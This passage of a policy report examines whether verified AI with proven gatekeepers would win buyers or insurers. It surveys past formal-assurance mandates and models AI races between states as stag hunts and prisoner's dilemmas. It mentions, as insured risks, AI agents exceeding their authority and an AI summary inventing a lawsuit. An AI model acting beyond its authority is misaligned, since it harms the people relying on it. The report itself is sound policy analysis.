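Anderson reports that when customers disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove them wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands customers had to prove the bank wrong. Banks in those three countries became careless, and American banks suffered much less fraud despite spending less on security. The savings a seller expects from preventing failures can therefore justify spending on verification only where the seller pays for those failures.

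Amazon also had mostly internal reasons for verifying its authorisation engine, namely speed and safer updates. It doesn't charge its cloud customers separately for the engine. Proof may still help attract customers who would otherwise choose a competitor, but nobody appears to have published a figure for this.

### What insurers do about AI

Insurers could give buyers a reason to pay more for verified AI, even if the buyers can't judge a specification themselves. If an insurer refused to cover unverified AI, companies that need insurance would have to buy verified AI. If it charged less to cover verified AI, vendors of verified AI could raise their prices by part of the discount.

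So far insurers have mostly responded to AI by excluding it. In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that the broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 2,369 exclusion records were in force across 49 states by mid-2026.

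These figures overstate how much cover companies have lost. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, told Hinton that an insurer can file an exclusion without applying it. Aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions it had asked regulators to approve. The law firm Jones Day wrote in *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) that many AI losses still fall under traditional policies.

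The standard insurance exclusions depend on whether generative AI caused the harm, so a company that puts a verified gatekeeper around a language model could lose its cover just like a company without one. The exclusions therefore give companies no reason to pay for a gatekeeper.

Specialised policies are more promising. Cowbell plans to sell AI liability insurance to small and medium-sized American firms from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The insurance would cover losses when an AI agent exceeds its authority or acts without required approval, among other failures. Engineers can often specify these limits. For example, a gatekeeper could prove that an agent never transfers more than £10,000 without a manager's approval. Cowbell also plans to cover inaccurate outputs and claims of discrimination,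 which are much harder to specify.

Ordinary security measures leave this need largely unmet. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them, or 92 per cent. Passwords and software updates can't show that an authorised AI system's decision was within its authority. But a gatekeeper would also have failed to prevent many of these incidents. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI search summary included a made-up lawsuit against it, and nobody can write a formal test that determines whether any given sentence about a company is true.

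Some insurers already use benchmarks, technical evaluations and certification to distinguish between AI systems. None appears to have published a discount for formal proof, and such a discount might cover little of the proof's cost. Suppose a company pays £200,000 a year for cover, of which the insurer expects to spend £120,000 on claims. If a gatekeeper halved the claims and the insurer passed on the whole saving, the company would save £60,000 a year, or £600,000 over ten years. A vendor would need at least 17 such customers to recover the cost of a £10 million proof.

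Insurers might value proof more as protection against many claims at once. According to aicentral, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company but would struggle if a fault in a widely used model led to thousands of claims at the same time. Gatekeepers could stop a shared fault from causing harm at every company, as long as the companies didn't also share a faulty specification. Insurers could then sell cover they would otherwise have to refuse.

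### Revenue and ARIA's estimate

The most direct evidence of a premium would be customers choosing verified AI over something cheaper. Investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into proof-writing start-ups such as Harmonic and Axiom Math, which shows what they expect customers to pay in future. Neither company appears to have published its revenue, so we can't tell whether customers are paying much yet. Even if they had, revenue from mathematicians who want help with theorems wouldn't show that hospitals or banks want verified AI.

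ARIA's figure of hundreds of millions of pounds a year is not evidence of revenue either. Ammann uses it as a threshold for choosing applications, such as grid balancing and clinical trial design, and gives no calculation for it. The figure also refers to social and economic benefits, most of which a vendor would never collect as revenue.

Only some of that benefit would come from trust. Suppose a verified controller saves a grid £300 million a year, and an unverified one would save £320 million. If the operator is willing to use either, the verified controller earns no premium and is worth £20 million less. If the operator would refuse the unverified controller, only verified AI can provide the £300 million. Estimating the premium from ARIA's figure therefore requires asking operators what they would refuse.

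### Buyers who accept unverified AI

Most buyers have adopted AI without proof that it is safe. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) cites a McKinsey finding that 88 per cent of organisations regularly use AI. This figure includes trivial uses, but adoption is also high in fields where mistakes can have serious consequences. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, without requiring formal proofs about their neural networks. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, three-quarters of financial firms already used AI, and nearly half said they only partly understood the AI they used. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84 per cent of programmers used AI tools or planned to, although more distrusted the tools' accuracy than trusted it.

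These buyers may know about the errors and have cheaper ways to deal with them. A doctor can look at the scan again, and a programmer can run tests. Their choices are strong evidence that high-stakes buyers don't generally refuse unverified AI, but weaker evidence about AI that acts alone, because people still check much of the work. Some buyers also don't know what risk they are taking. Kenneally says that most companies have lost insurance protection for AI without realising it, and they might become more cautious after an insurer rejects a large claim.

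No market yet has a documented price premium for verified AI. A premium is most likely where buyers bear the cost of failure, can write down what they need and employ people who can judge a specification. Electricity grids and shared cloud software meet these conditions, and AI agents that move money within fixed limits might too. For those agents, insurers could supply some of the expertise.

Even if all these markets develop, they will probably be small beside the rest of AI. The formula for relative value used an illustrative trust premium of 0.05. If unrestricted AI added £300 billion a year to Britain's output, as assumed earlier, that premium would equal £15 billion of work that buyers refuse to give to unverified systems. At £500 million per domain, buyers would have to refuse unverified AI in 30 of the roughly 40 domains on ARIA's list. If they refused it in only four, the premium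 would be worth £2 billion, less than 1 per cent of what unrestricted AI would add. That could support several profitable companies but would offset very little of what a country would give up under a verified-only regime.

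## What happened when governments and industries required formal assurance

If few buyers will pay extra for proof, a government or a large purchaser can require it, and several have tried since the 1980s. American schemes for secure computers certified very few products at their top levels. Britain's Ministry of Defence required formal methods (mathematical ways of specifying and checking software) in safety-critical military systems, and later replaced the rule. Formal methods are still used in smart cards, railway signalling and, to a lesser extent, avionics.

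### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense wanted computers that could hold secrets at several levels and be shared by people with different security clearances. In 1983 it published criteria for such computers in what became known as the Orange Book. Evaluators at a centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA) put each product in a class, from C1 (the lowest) through C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1 (the highest).

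A computer in class B1 or above had to enforce two rules that users couldn't switch off. A program at the "secret" level could not read top-secret files or write to unclassified ones, so a malicious program could not simply copy a secret into a public file. For A1, the vendor also had to supply a formal model of these rules, a formal specification of the design, and a proof that the two agreed. Early drafts included a higher class, A2, that required proofs about the program's source code. According to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), the final version only discussed such proofs as something that might come after A1.

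No vendor had to seek an A1 rating. The NSA's centre expected vendors to start at C2 and move up as customers asked for more. But buyers accepted lower ratings than the government recommended. Smith (2001) points out in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* that most vendors of computers that mixed classification levels applied for B1, although Defense Department guidance did not recommend B1 for such computers.

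Smith also gives the best cost figures, from LOCK, a government-funded project that aimed to meet or exceed A1. Formal specification and proof took 37,581 hours, which added 58 per cent to the cost of the security-critical software. At 1,800 hours a year, that is about 21 person-years, roughly what the proof of seL4 took. LOCK's security-critical software was much larger than seL4, at 115,887 lines, but its proofs covered only the design. Across the whole project, high-assurance work added 26 per cent to costs.

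This work found 68 per cent of the security flaws detected in LOCK's critical mechanisms. But when the developers turned LOCK into a product for guarding military email, only 14 per cent of all the flaws they found were of a kind that formal methods could detect. LOCK ran at about 97 per cent of the speed of an ordinary Unix computer, though it had an extra processor to make its security decisions.

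Lipner's table lists 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998, including repeats, and only four were at A1. Honeywell's SCOMP was the first product to pass, but the company sold fewer than 30 and never broke even on it. When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent compared with B3, so the company dropped the formal work. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation.

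Digital Equipment Corporation, then a leading computer maker, began planning a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981. It had a prototype running by 1984 and started full tests at customers' sites in late 1989. The tests went well, and Paul Karger and the other developers were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled it in 1990.

Lipner, the manager responsible, concluded that sales would never cover the cost of the remaining development. By then the kernel's intended hardware was slow and expensive compared with newer machines. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect office computers. Customers were also moving from shared computers to workstations, and export controls would have blocked many foreign sales. Lipner had an interest in defending his decision, but Honeywell's experience with SCOMP supports his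 conclusion.

Disputes over the meaning of the criteria made evaluation harder. The people who wrote the criteria had worked on computer security together for years, and they removed from the final text a list of real systems that would fit each class. Evaluators had to interpret the criteria without those examples. They made one vendor isolate its security software from untrusted users and programs on a computer that had neither and ran only administrative functions. An online forum for debating interpretations collected more than 2,500 entries.

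The rules also suited few customers. They forbade an officer from reading a secret message and then sending an unclassified reply from the same program, because that counted as writing to a lower level. The Naval Research Laboratory found that a military email system built on the formal model was almost unusable. Designers could exempt trusted programs, but every exemption weakened the guarantee. Commercial customers mostly didn't want the rules.

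In 1987 the government lowered its aim and, under the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, which needed no formal proof. Evaluations at C2 and B1 increased, and those two classes account for 60 of the 76 evaluations in Lipner's table. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book in 1999. In 2014 the American body that runs the scheme concluded that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost.

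### The separation-kernel profile

The Common Criteria grade a product's assurance separately from its security features, so a simple device can earn a high grade. Of the seven levels, EAL6 requires a formal model of the product's security rules, and EAL7 adds a formal specification and a formal description of the high-level design.

Some EAL7 products are very simple. Fox-IT's data diode connects two networks with an optical link that can carry data in only one direction, because one end has a light source and the other has only a detector. "Nothing travels back" is much easier to specify than everything a secure operating system should do.

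The US government tried to bring high assurance to a more general product, the separation kernel, which divides a computer into compartments and lets data pass between them only along approved routes. The Information Assurance Directorate's *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007) specified the features and evidence a vendor needed for a certificate. Levin, Nguyen and colleagues call it the first government-sanctioned high-robustness profile for a product in *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (2010).

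According to Green Hills Software's *Security-Critical Overview*, the company's own INTEGRITY-178 was the only operating system ever to meet the government's profile. It passed at EAL6+ in 2008, and Green Hills Software (2011) announced a second certificate in March 2011. The government withdrew the profile later that year.

NIAP, the partnership that runs the American scheme, reported that supporting these evaluations had revealed several difficulties, including assurance maintenance, which means keeping a certificate valid as the product changes. For example, the second certificate, listed in sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, covered version 4.2 of the operating system on one model of circuit card with one version of a processor. Improving any of these would have taken the product outside what the evaluators had examined.

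The NSA still considered separation kernels a sound choice for security-critical systems after the profile was withdrawn, according to Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020). Green Hills told the magazine that it continued to supply evidence at the same level to customers who needed it. If so, the product kept some of its market.

### Smart cards

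Smart cards are the main commercial success for high assurance levels. Chip makers such as Infineon, NXP and Samsung sell chips certified at EAL6+, and hundreds of smart-card products have certificates at EAL5 or above. Bank card networks and governments that issue passports often require certification, so a supplier without a certificate can't bid for that work, although chip makers have no general legal duty to get certified.

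These buyers have good reasons to insist. A thief can attack a stolen card in a laboratory for weeks, and a bank can't easily repair a fault in 50 million cards that customers already carry. A certificate also costs little per card. At an assumed $100 an hour, LOCK's formal work would have cost about $3.8 million. That is about $125,000 per computer if spread over 30 computers, the upper limit of SCOMP's sales, but less than four cents per chip if spread over 100 million chips.

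Smart-card makers have also found a way to limit repeated work. Once evaluators have certified a chip, a company that writes software for it, such as a payment application, can reuse the results. The evaluators then assess only the software and how it uses the chip.

Certification has not guaranteed sales. Mondex, an electronic purse, reached the highest level of an earlier European scheme in 1999 with the help of formal proofs, but too few shops and customers wanted to use it.

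### Defence Standard 00-55

Britain went further than the United States by making formal methods compulsory for a whole category of software. The Ministry of Defence's *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment Part 1* (1991) applied to all software in defence equipment that the ministry designated as safety-critical, and to the tools used to write and test that software if a fault in them could be dangerous. Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, observed that the mandate covered a large and influential industry. The rule was controversial, and *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* describes it as a forum for the fears and hopes of people who worked on safety-critical software.

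The standard's costs are hard to establish, because each project was judged within its own contract and nobody appears to have published a count of those that complied. One early project did keep useful records for SHOLIS, a system that advises a ship's crew whether a helicopter can land safely. Its developers reported in 2000 that proofs about the specification found 16 per cent of the faults and took 2.5 per cent of the effort. Testing individual parts of the program found about as many faults but took 25 per cent of the effort.

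This suggests that proof could have saved money if it had replaced some of the testing, but the Ministry of Defence required both. Its 1997 revision of the rule, *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment*, still required formal specification and design alongside automated analysis and testing, according to Escher Technologies, which sells verification tools.

In December 2004 a new version of a companion standard, 00-56, superseded the revised rule. *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4* discusses a later, goal-based edition, which requires developers to show how they achieved safety but lets them choose their evidence. This is close to the safety cases some people now propose for AI. However, project teams had little guidance on how to judge whether the evidence about software was good enough. Escher Technologies reports that developers often went back to the superseded standard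 for help.

The Ministry of Defence later reused the number 00-55 for a standard with a different approach. *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2016) includes sections on selecting standards and an annex on adopting open standards, so a supplier could build on rules that civilian industries already used.

### Paris Métro line 14

Paris Metro Line 14 opened in 1998 with driverless trains. RATP, the city's public transport operator, wanted strong evidence that the control software would keep trains apart and keep the doors closed between stations. Its supplier, Matra Transport, used the B method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial had devised.

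Engineers using B begin with a short mathematical description of what the software must always ensure, such as that two trains never occupy the same section of track. They add detail in steps, proving at each step that the new version still meets the requirements of the previous one. The last version is close enough to an ordinary program that a tool can translate it into a conventional programming language.

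For line 14, this produced about 86,000 lines of code and required 27,800 proofs. According to Abrial, software found more than 90 per cent of the proofs automatically, and people spent about seven person-months on the rest. That is far less than the 11 person-years of proof work specific to seL4, but it excludes the labour of writing the mathematical descriptions. Matra relied on the proofs instead of testing the individual parts of the proven software, and later tests of the whole system found no errors in that software.

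Siemens took over Matra's business and used B on other railways, including New York's Canarsie line. The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, came out in 2001, after line 14 had opened. At its two highest safety levels it "highly recommended" formal methods, so a supplier could leave them out only if it justified another approach. EN 50716 replaced the standard in 2023, and railway suppliers still use B.

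### Avionics

Makers of software for civil aircraft normally follow DO-178C, which dates from 2011, to satisfy regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration. Its most demanding level applies where a software failure could cause a crash. At that level, developers must trace every requirement to code and tests, and show that the tests thoroughly exercise the program's logic.

No rule requires makers of aircraft software to use formal proof. DO-333, a supplement to the aviation software standard, lets them use it in place of some reviews and tests if they can show that the method is sound and its assumptions are justified. They must still run some tests on the aircraft's actual computer, because a proof about the program doesn't show that the hardware matches the mathematical model. Airbus had already replaced some tests of small program units with proofs on the A380, under an earlier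 version of the rules.

Nobody appears to have published a count of systems approved with help from DO-333, and most developers probably still rely on tests. So its survival is only modest evidence of success, especially since a rule that permits proof is much easier to keep in place than one that requires it.

### The record compared

| Regime | Requirement | Who was bound | Cost or delay | Products that passed | Outcome |
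|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, class A1 | Formal model and specification; proof about the design | Only vendors that wanted the rating | 58% more for LOCK's critical software; five years to evaluate Blacker | Four of 76 evaluations | Common Criteria replaced it in 1999 |
| Separation-kernel profile | EAL6+ | Only vendors that wanted the certificate | No published cost; certificates hard to maintain | One operating system, twice | Withdrawn in 2011 |
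| Smart cards | Usually EAL5+ or EAL6+ | Suppliers to buyers that demand it | Cost shared among millions of cards | Hundreds | Continues |
| Defence Standard 00-55 | Formal methods as well as tests | Suppliers of safety-critical defence software | Specification proofs took 2.5% of SHOLIS's effort | No published count | Goal-based standard replaced it in 2004 |
| Line 14 and EN 50128 | Proof on line 14; "highly recommended" in the standard | Matra; later, railway suppliers | Seven person-months of manual proof on line 14 | Line 14 and several later railways | B continues under a new standard |
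| DO-178C with DO-333 | Proof may replace some tests | Makers of civil aircraft software | Some savings on tests | No published count | Continues |

### Why some requirements lasted

The size of the software explains little. Digital's kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements and line 14's proven software had 86,000 lines, so the successful project was at least as large. A stable, agreed specification matters more. Everyone agreed that trains must not collide, and that requirement had not changed ten years later. The Orange Book expected multilevel security to become just as widely accepted, but most customers found that it kept them from ordinary work. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* adds that the Orange Book's classes explicitly addressed standalone computers, and customers soon connected theirs to networks.

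Slow evaluation does the most harm when a product has a short life. Five years of evaluation would be a sixth of the life of a 30-year signalling system, but it could take up the entire commercial life of a computer. Smart-card chips also change every few years, and their makers cope by reusing earlier results. This explanation fits these cases well, but it doesn't account for Defence Standard 00-55, since military equipment often stays in service for decades.

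A strong purchaser helps only under some conditions. RATP was buying a system made for its own line, so the price could include the proofs. The Department of Defense was a far larger customer, but it wanted vendors to develop secure products at their own expense and sell them to everyone. Lipner concludes that the government was too small a part of the computer market to change how vendors built their products.

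The purchaser also has to enforce its own rule. People in the American industry recalled that officials would ask for strong security and then waive or weaken the requirement. Britain's Ministry of Defence made a similar mistake when it ordered eight Chinook Mark 3 helicopters in 1995. The National Audit Office found that the contract didn't require the software evidence that British standards called for. Boeing delivered the helicopters in 2001, but the ministry couldn't show that their cockpit software was safe, and they spent most of the decade in storage. In civil aviation, an airline that wants a new aircraft quickly can't waive the safety rules, because a separate regulator makes that decision.

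Liability is a less convincing explanation. Railways, airlines and banks pay when their systems fail, and this probably makes them more careful. But the threat of serious criminal penalties for anyone who set up a system that leaked secrets did not create a market for A1. Smith heard defence officials call multilevel computers "felony boxes" because of this threat.

The clearest difference between these cases may be whether proof replaced other work. An A1 vendor had to meet the requirements of the lower classes and also pay for proofs. Suppliers under Defence Standard 00-55 had to prove and test. On line 14 and at Airbus, proof replaced expensive tests, as it did at Intel. The cases also differ in other ways, so they aren't enough to determine how much each cause contributed. But no regime described here kept proof compulsory for long when it added cost without replacing other work.

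### AI models released every few months

An evaluation as long as Blacker's would be useless for an AI model that its developer replaces every four months, because 15 newer models would appear before the evaluation ended. Even a one-year evaluation would leave the certified model three releases behind. If each release were worth 10 per cent more than the last, the certified model would be worth about 25 per cent less than the newest one.

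The obvious solution is to certify the gatekeeper and let developers change the AI behind it. LOCK's designers similarly kept their version of Unix outside the security-critical software so that Unix needed no high-assurance work. With a certified gatekeeper, a grid operator could install a better model every few months without another evaluation, because the gatekeeper would reject the new model's unsafe orders too.

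This works as long as the task and its world model stay the same. But people usually want a new AI model because it can do new things, and each new task would need its own specification. World models need regular updates too, so a certificate that covered only one exact version, like INTEGRITY-178's, would soon be out of date. Regulators would do better to follow the smart-card industry by certifying the proof checker once and evaluating only the parts of the model and specification that change.

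Governments could also make proof more attractive by requiring more rigorous testing. Aircraft makers have a reason to use DO-333 because the tests it can replace are compulsory and expensive. AI developers have no comparable expense to avoid. If a law required millions of failure-free trials for each new version, a proof that regulators accepted instead might be cheaper, at least for tasks that someone can specify.

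Waivers would be a greater danger for AI than they were for computers. A government that wants the most capable AI for its own defence would have a strong reason to exempt itself, as the European Union has done for military AI. Experience with civil aircraft suggests giving the decision on waivers to a regulator that doesn't buy or use the systems.

These older regimes are a limited guide to a verified-only regime for AI because they all covered a small part of the economy and left other software alone. Even on line 14, Matra used B only for the safety-critical software. A verified-only regime would apply to every task that advanced AI performs, including tasks that nobody can specify. None of these cases shows what such a rule would cost or whether a government could keep it in force.

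DO-178C and EN 50128 are also meant for software whose designers can explain what each part is for. Nobody can trace a language model's weights to written requirements. A regulator could apply these standards to a gatekeeper, but would have to change them a great deal to apply them to the AI behind it.

Verified AI's biggest advantage over the evaluations of the 1980s is faster checking. Evaluators then had to read long documents and use slow, unreliable proof tools, whereas a modern checker can verify a large library of proofs in minutes. Renewing a certificate after a small change should therefore be much quicker. But faster checking would not have settled whether a computer with no untrusted users needed protection from them, and regulators would face similar arguments over the specification for every new use of AI.

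## When rivals would gain by keeping to verified AI

If only one country adopted a rule allowing only verified AI, it would be at a disadvantage to its rivals. But if every rival adopted the rule, each might do better than in a race that could end in disaster. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when rivals would keep to such an agreement without being forced.

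Suppose two rival states each choose between holding back, by using only verified AI, and racing with unrestricted AI. The game they are playing depends on how each state ranks the four possible outcomes, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

| Game | Both hold back | Both race | Only this state races | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
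| Stag hunt | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In a deadlock, both states would rather race than reach an agreement, so they have nothing to negotiate. In a prisoner's dilemma, both would rather have an agreement, but each gains by racing, whatever the other does, so the agreement fails unless someone enforces it.

The stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. In an AI race with this structure, a state that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too. Mutual restraint is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. But mutual racing is also an equilibrium, so a state that expects its rival to race will race too.

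The same rivals can face different games at different stages. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the example of nuclear weapons. If building them lowers a state's payoff by 1 but lets it take 2 from an unarmed opponent, deciding whether to build them is a prisoner's dilemma. Once both sides can retaliate, deciding whether to use them is a stag hunt.

The risk of disaster can also make safe development better for both rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who develop AI unsafely earn 2 points each per round, while two who develop it safely earn 1. A single round is therefore a deadlock. But unsafe players build up a risk of losing everything. Over a whole race, two safe players can expect 59 points each, and two unsafe players can expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. If the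 risk of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent, both would do better by staying safe, although unsafe development still earns more points in each round.

### ARIA's model

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) applies this reasoning to verified AI. Dalrymple, who wrote it, imagined states using only verified AI until it had made the world resilient enough to withstand rogue AI, and then releasing the full potential of superhuman AI. He claimed that cooperation could become an equilibrium if the restriction lasted less than 15 years and verified AI meanwhile yielded more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's potential value.

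His main assumptions were:

- Winning the race with unrestricted AI, without an accident, is worth 1. An accident is worth 0 to both states.
- The chance of an accident is 50 per cent with unrestricted AI and 0.6 per cent with verified AI.
- The loser keeps 10 per cent of the winner's value if the winner used unrestricted AI, but at least 99 per cent if the winner used verified AI.
- A state that holds back alone has a 5 per cent chance of winning. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
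- States discount future value at 5.33 per cent a year, the main US interest rate when he wrote.

Suppose the restriction lasts 10 years and verified AI yields 16.9 per cent of unrestricted AI's value during that time. At this discount rate, the first 10 years account for about 41 per cent of all future value. Each state loses most of the value from those years but keeps the other 59 per cent, so mutual restraint is worth about 0.66 to it.

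If one state races while its rival holds back, the racing state has a 95 per cent chance of winning but a 50 per cent chance of an accident, which makes racing worth about 0.48. The small chance that the cautious rival wins and shares the benefits raises this to 0.51. The rival gets 0.08. If both states race, each gets 0.28.

If its rival keeps the agreement, a state gets 0.66 by keeping it too and 0.51 by breaking it. If its rival breaks the agreement, the state gets 0.28 by breaking it too and 0.08 by keeping it. The game is therefore a stag hunt, in which each state does best by doing what its rival does. With these payoffs, a state should keep the agreement only if it thinks its rival is at least 57 per cent likely to keep it.

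Dalrymple chose the 50 per cent accident risk as the "minimally confident" value, halfway between certain safety and certain disaster, rather than estimating it from evidence about AI. Recalculating with his other parameters unchanged shows that cooperation is an equilibrium only if the accident risk is at least about 34 per cent. That minimum falls to about 9 per cent at a discount rate of 1 per cent, which he considered for people who care more about the distant future.

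### Checking the 15-year claim

Dalrymple took the current perception to be that the restriction would last 30 years and verified AI would yield 3 per cent of unrestricted AI's value, figures that produce a deadlock. A successful programme would change the perception to 13 years and 6 per cent, and he expected the reality to be better still, at 10 years and about 20 per cent. Either of these pairs of figures produces a stag hunt instead.

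The boundaries of the stag-hunt region, calculated from his parameters, are curves, because a shorter restriction makes up for a lower yield. If the restriction never ended, verified AI would have to yield just over 50 per cent of the value for cooperation to be an equilibrium. If it lasted less than about 13 years, cooperation would be an equilibrium even if verified AI yielded nothing. The chart's text description seems to exclude both points, because it gives the region as 14 years or less and 50 per cent of the value or more. But those figures are roughly the two ends of one curve, and a point doesn't have to satisfy both conditions.

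The points fit the model, but the claim in the text is slightly overstated. With a yield of 5 per cent, the restriction can last only about 14 years, and a 15-year restriction needs a yield of about 9 per cent. The point at 13 years and 6 per cent is also fragile, because each state would have to be about 87 per cent sure that its rival would hold back.

A yield of zero can be enough, which is surprising because much of ARIA's programme was meant to show that verified AI is economically valuable. Value probably matters more in practice than in the model, because states would use verified AI to build the defences that let them lift the restriction. A system that could do little useful work would make the restriction last longer.

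### Why duration matters so much

A simpler game, this reference's own, makes the effect of duration easier to see. Let v be the economic competitiveness of verified AI and T the length of the restriction in years. Cooperation is then worth

v(1 − d) + d, where d = e^(−0.05T)

Here d is the share of total value that comes after the restriction ends, at a discount rate of 5 per cent. A state that defects alone always wins the race, but with probability q it suffers a catastrophe that leaves it with a payoff of 0, so its expected payoff is 1 − q. Cooperation holds if it is worth more than 1 − q.

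| Duration, T | Competitiveness, v | Value of cooperation | Cooperation holds if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 13 years | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 10 years | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Almost all of the improvement from the first row to the second comes from the shorter restriction. Doubling v to 0.06 while T stays at 30 years adds only 0.02 to the value of cooperation, whereas cutting T to 13 years while v stays at 0.03 adds 0.29. v would have to rise to 0.40 to add as much with a 30-year restriction.

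In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, Dalrymple said that states could hold off on full superintelligence for about 12 years at ordinary discount rates, and for much longer at the lower rates some people use for climate change. Lower discount rates also allow longer restrictions in the simpler game, where a 26-year restriction at 2.5 per cent loses no more value than a 13-year one at 5 per cent.

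If the restriction were permanent, nothing would come after it, so d would be zero and cooperation would be worth only v. With v at 0.20, as in the first example of the relative value formula, states would cooperate only if they thought a lone defector had more than an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. ARIA's argument therefore supports a temporary verified-only regime much better than a permanent one.

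The game also assumes that a lone defector always wins. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) instead makes the defector's chance of winning depend on how quickly its rival detects the violation. If detection were fast enough to cut that chance to one half, and the loser got nothing, defecting would be worth at most 0.5. Cooperation in the second and third rows would then hold whatever the risk of catastrophe.

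### Disagreement about the danger

Rivals may estimate q differently, and the less worried one can cause the agreement to fail. Suppose one state puts the chance of catastrophe at 60 per cent and the other at 35. With a 13-year restriction and v at 0.06, the more worried state would rather cooperate. The other expects 0.65 from defecting and 0.55 from cooperating, so it defects. The more worried state can foresee this and may then race too, even though it believes the race will probably end in catastrophe.

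Better verified AI can sometimes overcome the disagreement. With a 10-year restriction and v at 0.20, cooperation is worth 0.69, so both states would keep to it. But this would require a risk of 31 per cent, and many experts put the risk well below that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. At a risk of 10 per cent, cooperation would hold for less than three years even with v at 0.20.

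However, both games so far probably understate the case for cooperation. In both, a catastrophe and a year without any benefit from AI are each worth 0, as if doing without AI were as bad as human extinction. But a state that gave up AI would still have its people and the rest of its economy.

Roussel and colleagues, who include Aguirre, allow for a catastrophe that does more harm than winning does good. In the simpler game, if that harm is C times the value of winning, a lone defector's expected gain is 1 − q − qC. At the 15 per cent risk Roussel and colleagues assume, cooperation holds if C is more than about 2 with a 13-year restriction, or more than about 4 with a 30-year one. Most people would consider extinction more than four times as bad as losing a race, so even a modest risk could be enough to sustain cooperation if governments took it seriously.

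*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the prospect of a worse disaster need not deter anyone from deploying artificial general intelligence. The threat of greater destruction makes a state more cautious in a nuclear standoff because it can expect to survive if it doesn't strike. But a state that waits in an AI race can still be destroyed by a catastrophe its rival causes.

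Both conclusions can be right, depending on what a state expects its rival to do. If the rival will hold back, racing creates a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist, so a larger C gives the state more reason not to race. If the rival will race anyway and the danger is the same whether one state races or two, C makes no difference to the choice. Making governments more afraid of AI therefore helps mainly if they also have reason to trust each other to hold back.

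Roussel and colleagues find that, under some conditions, a leading state would pause but a weaker one would race, because the leader's pause gives the weaker state a chance to catch up. Both states are most tempted to cut corners on safety when they are nearly level.

### Races with partial precautions

States and companies can also choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

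If n teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses

s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if this formula gives 1 or more. With two teams, μ = 1 and the maximum enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, both choose complete safety, because losing to the other isn't bad enough to justify any risk. (ARIA's assumption that the loser keeps 10 per cent corresponds to an enmity of 0.9.)

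Safety also improves as μ rises, because skill then matters more than skimping on safety. Verified AI that performed nearly as well as unrestricted AI would have a similar effect, since a team would gain little by skipping verification.

Information can make the race more dangerous. If the two hostile teams each learn their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak will take large risks to win.

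In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if the danger is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. At intermediate levels either outcome is possible, much as in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder.

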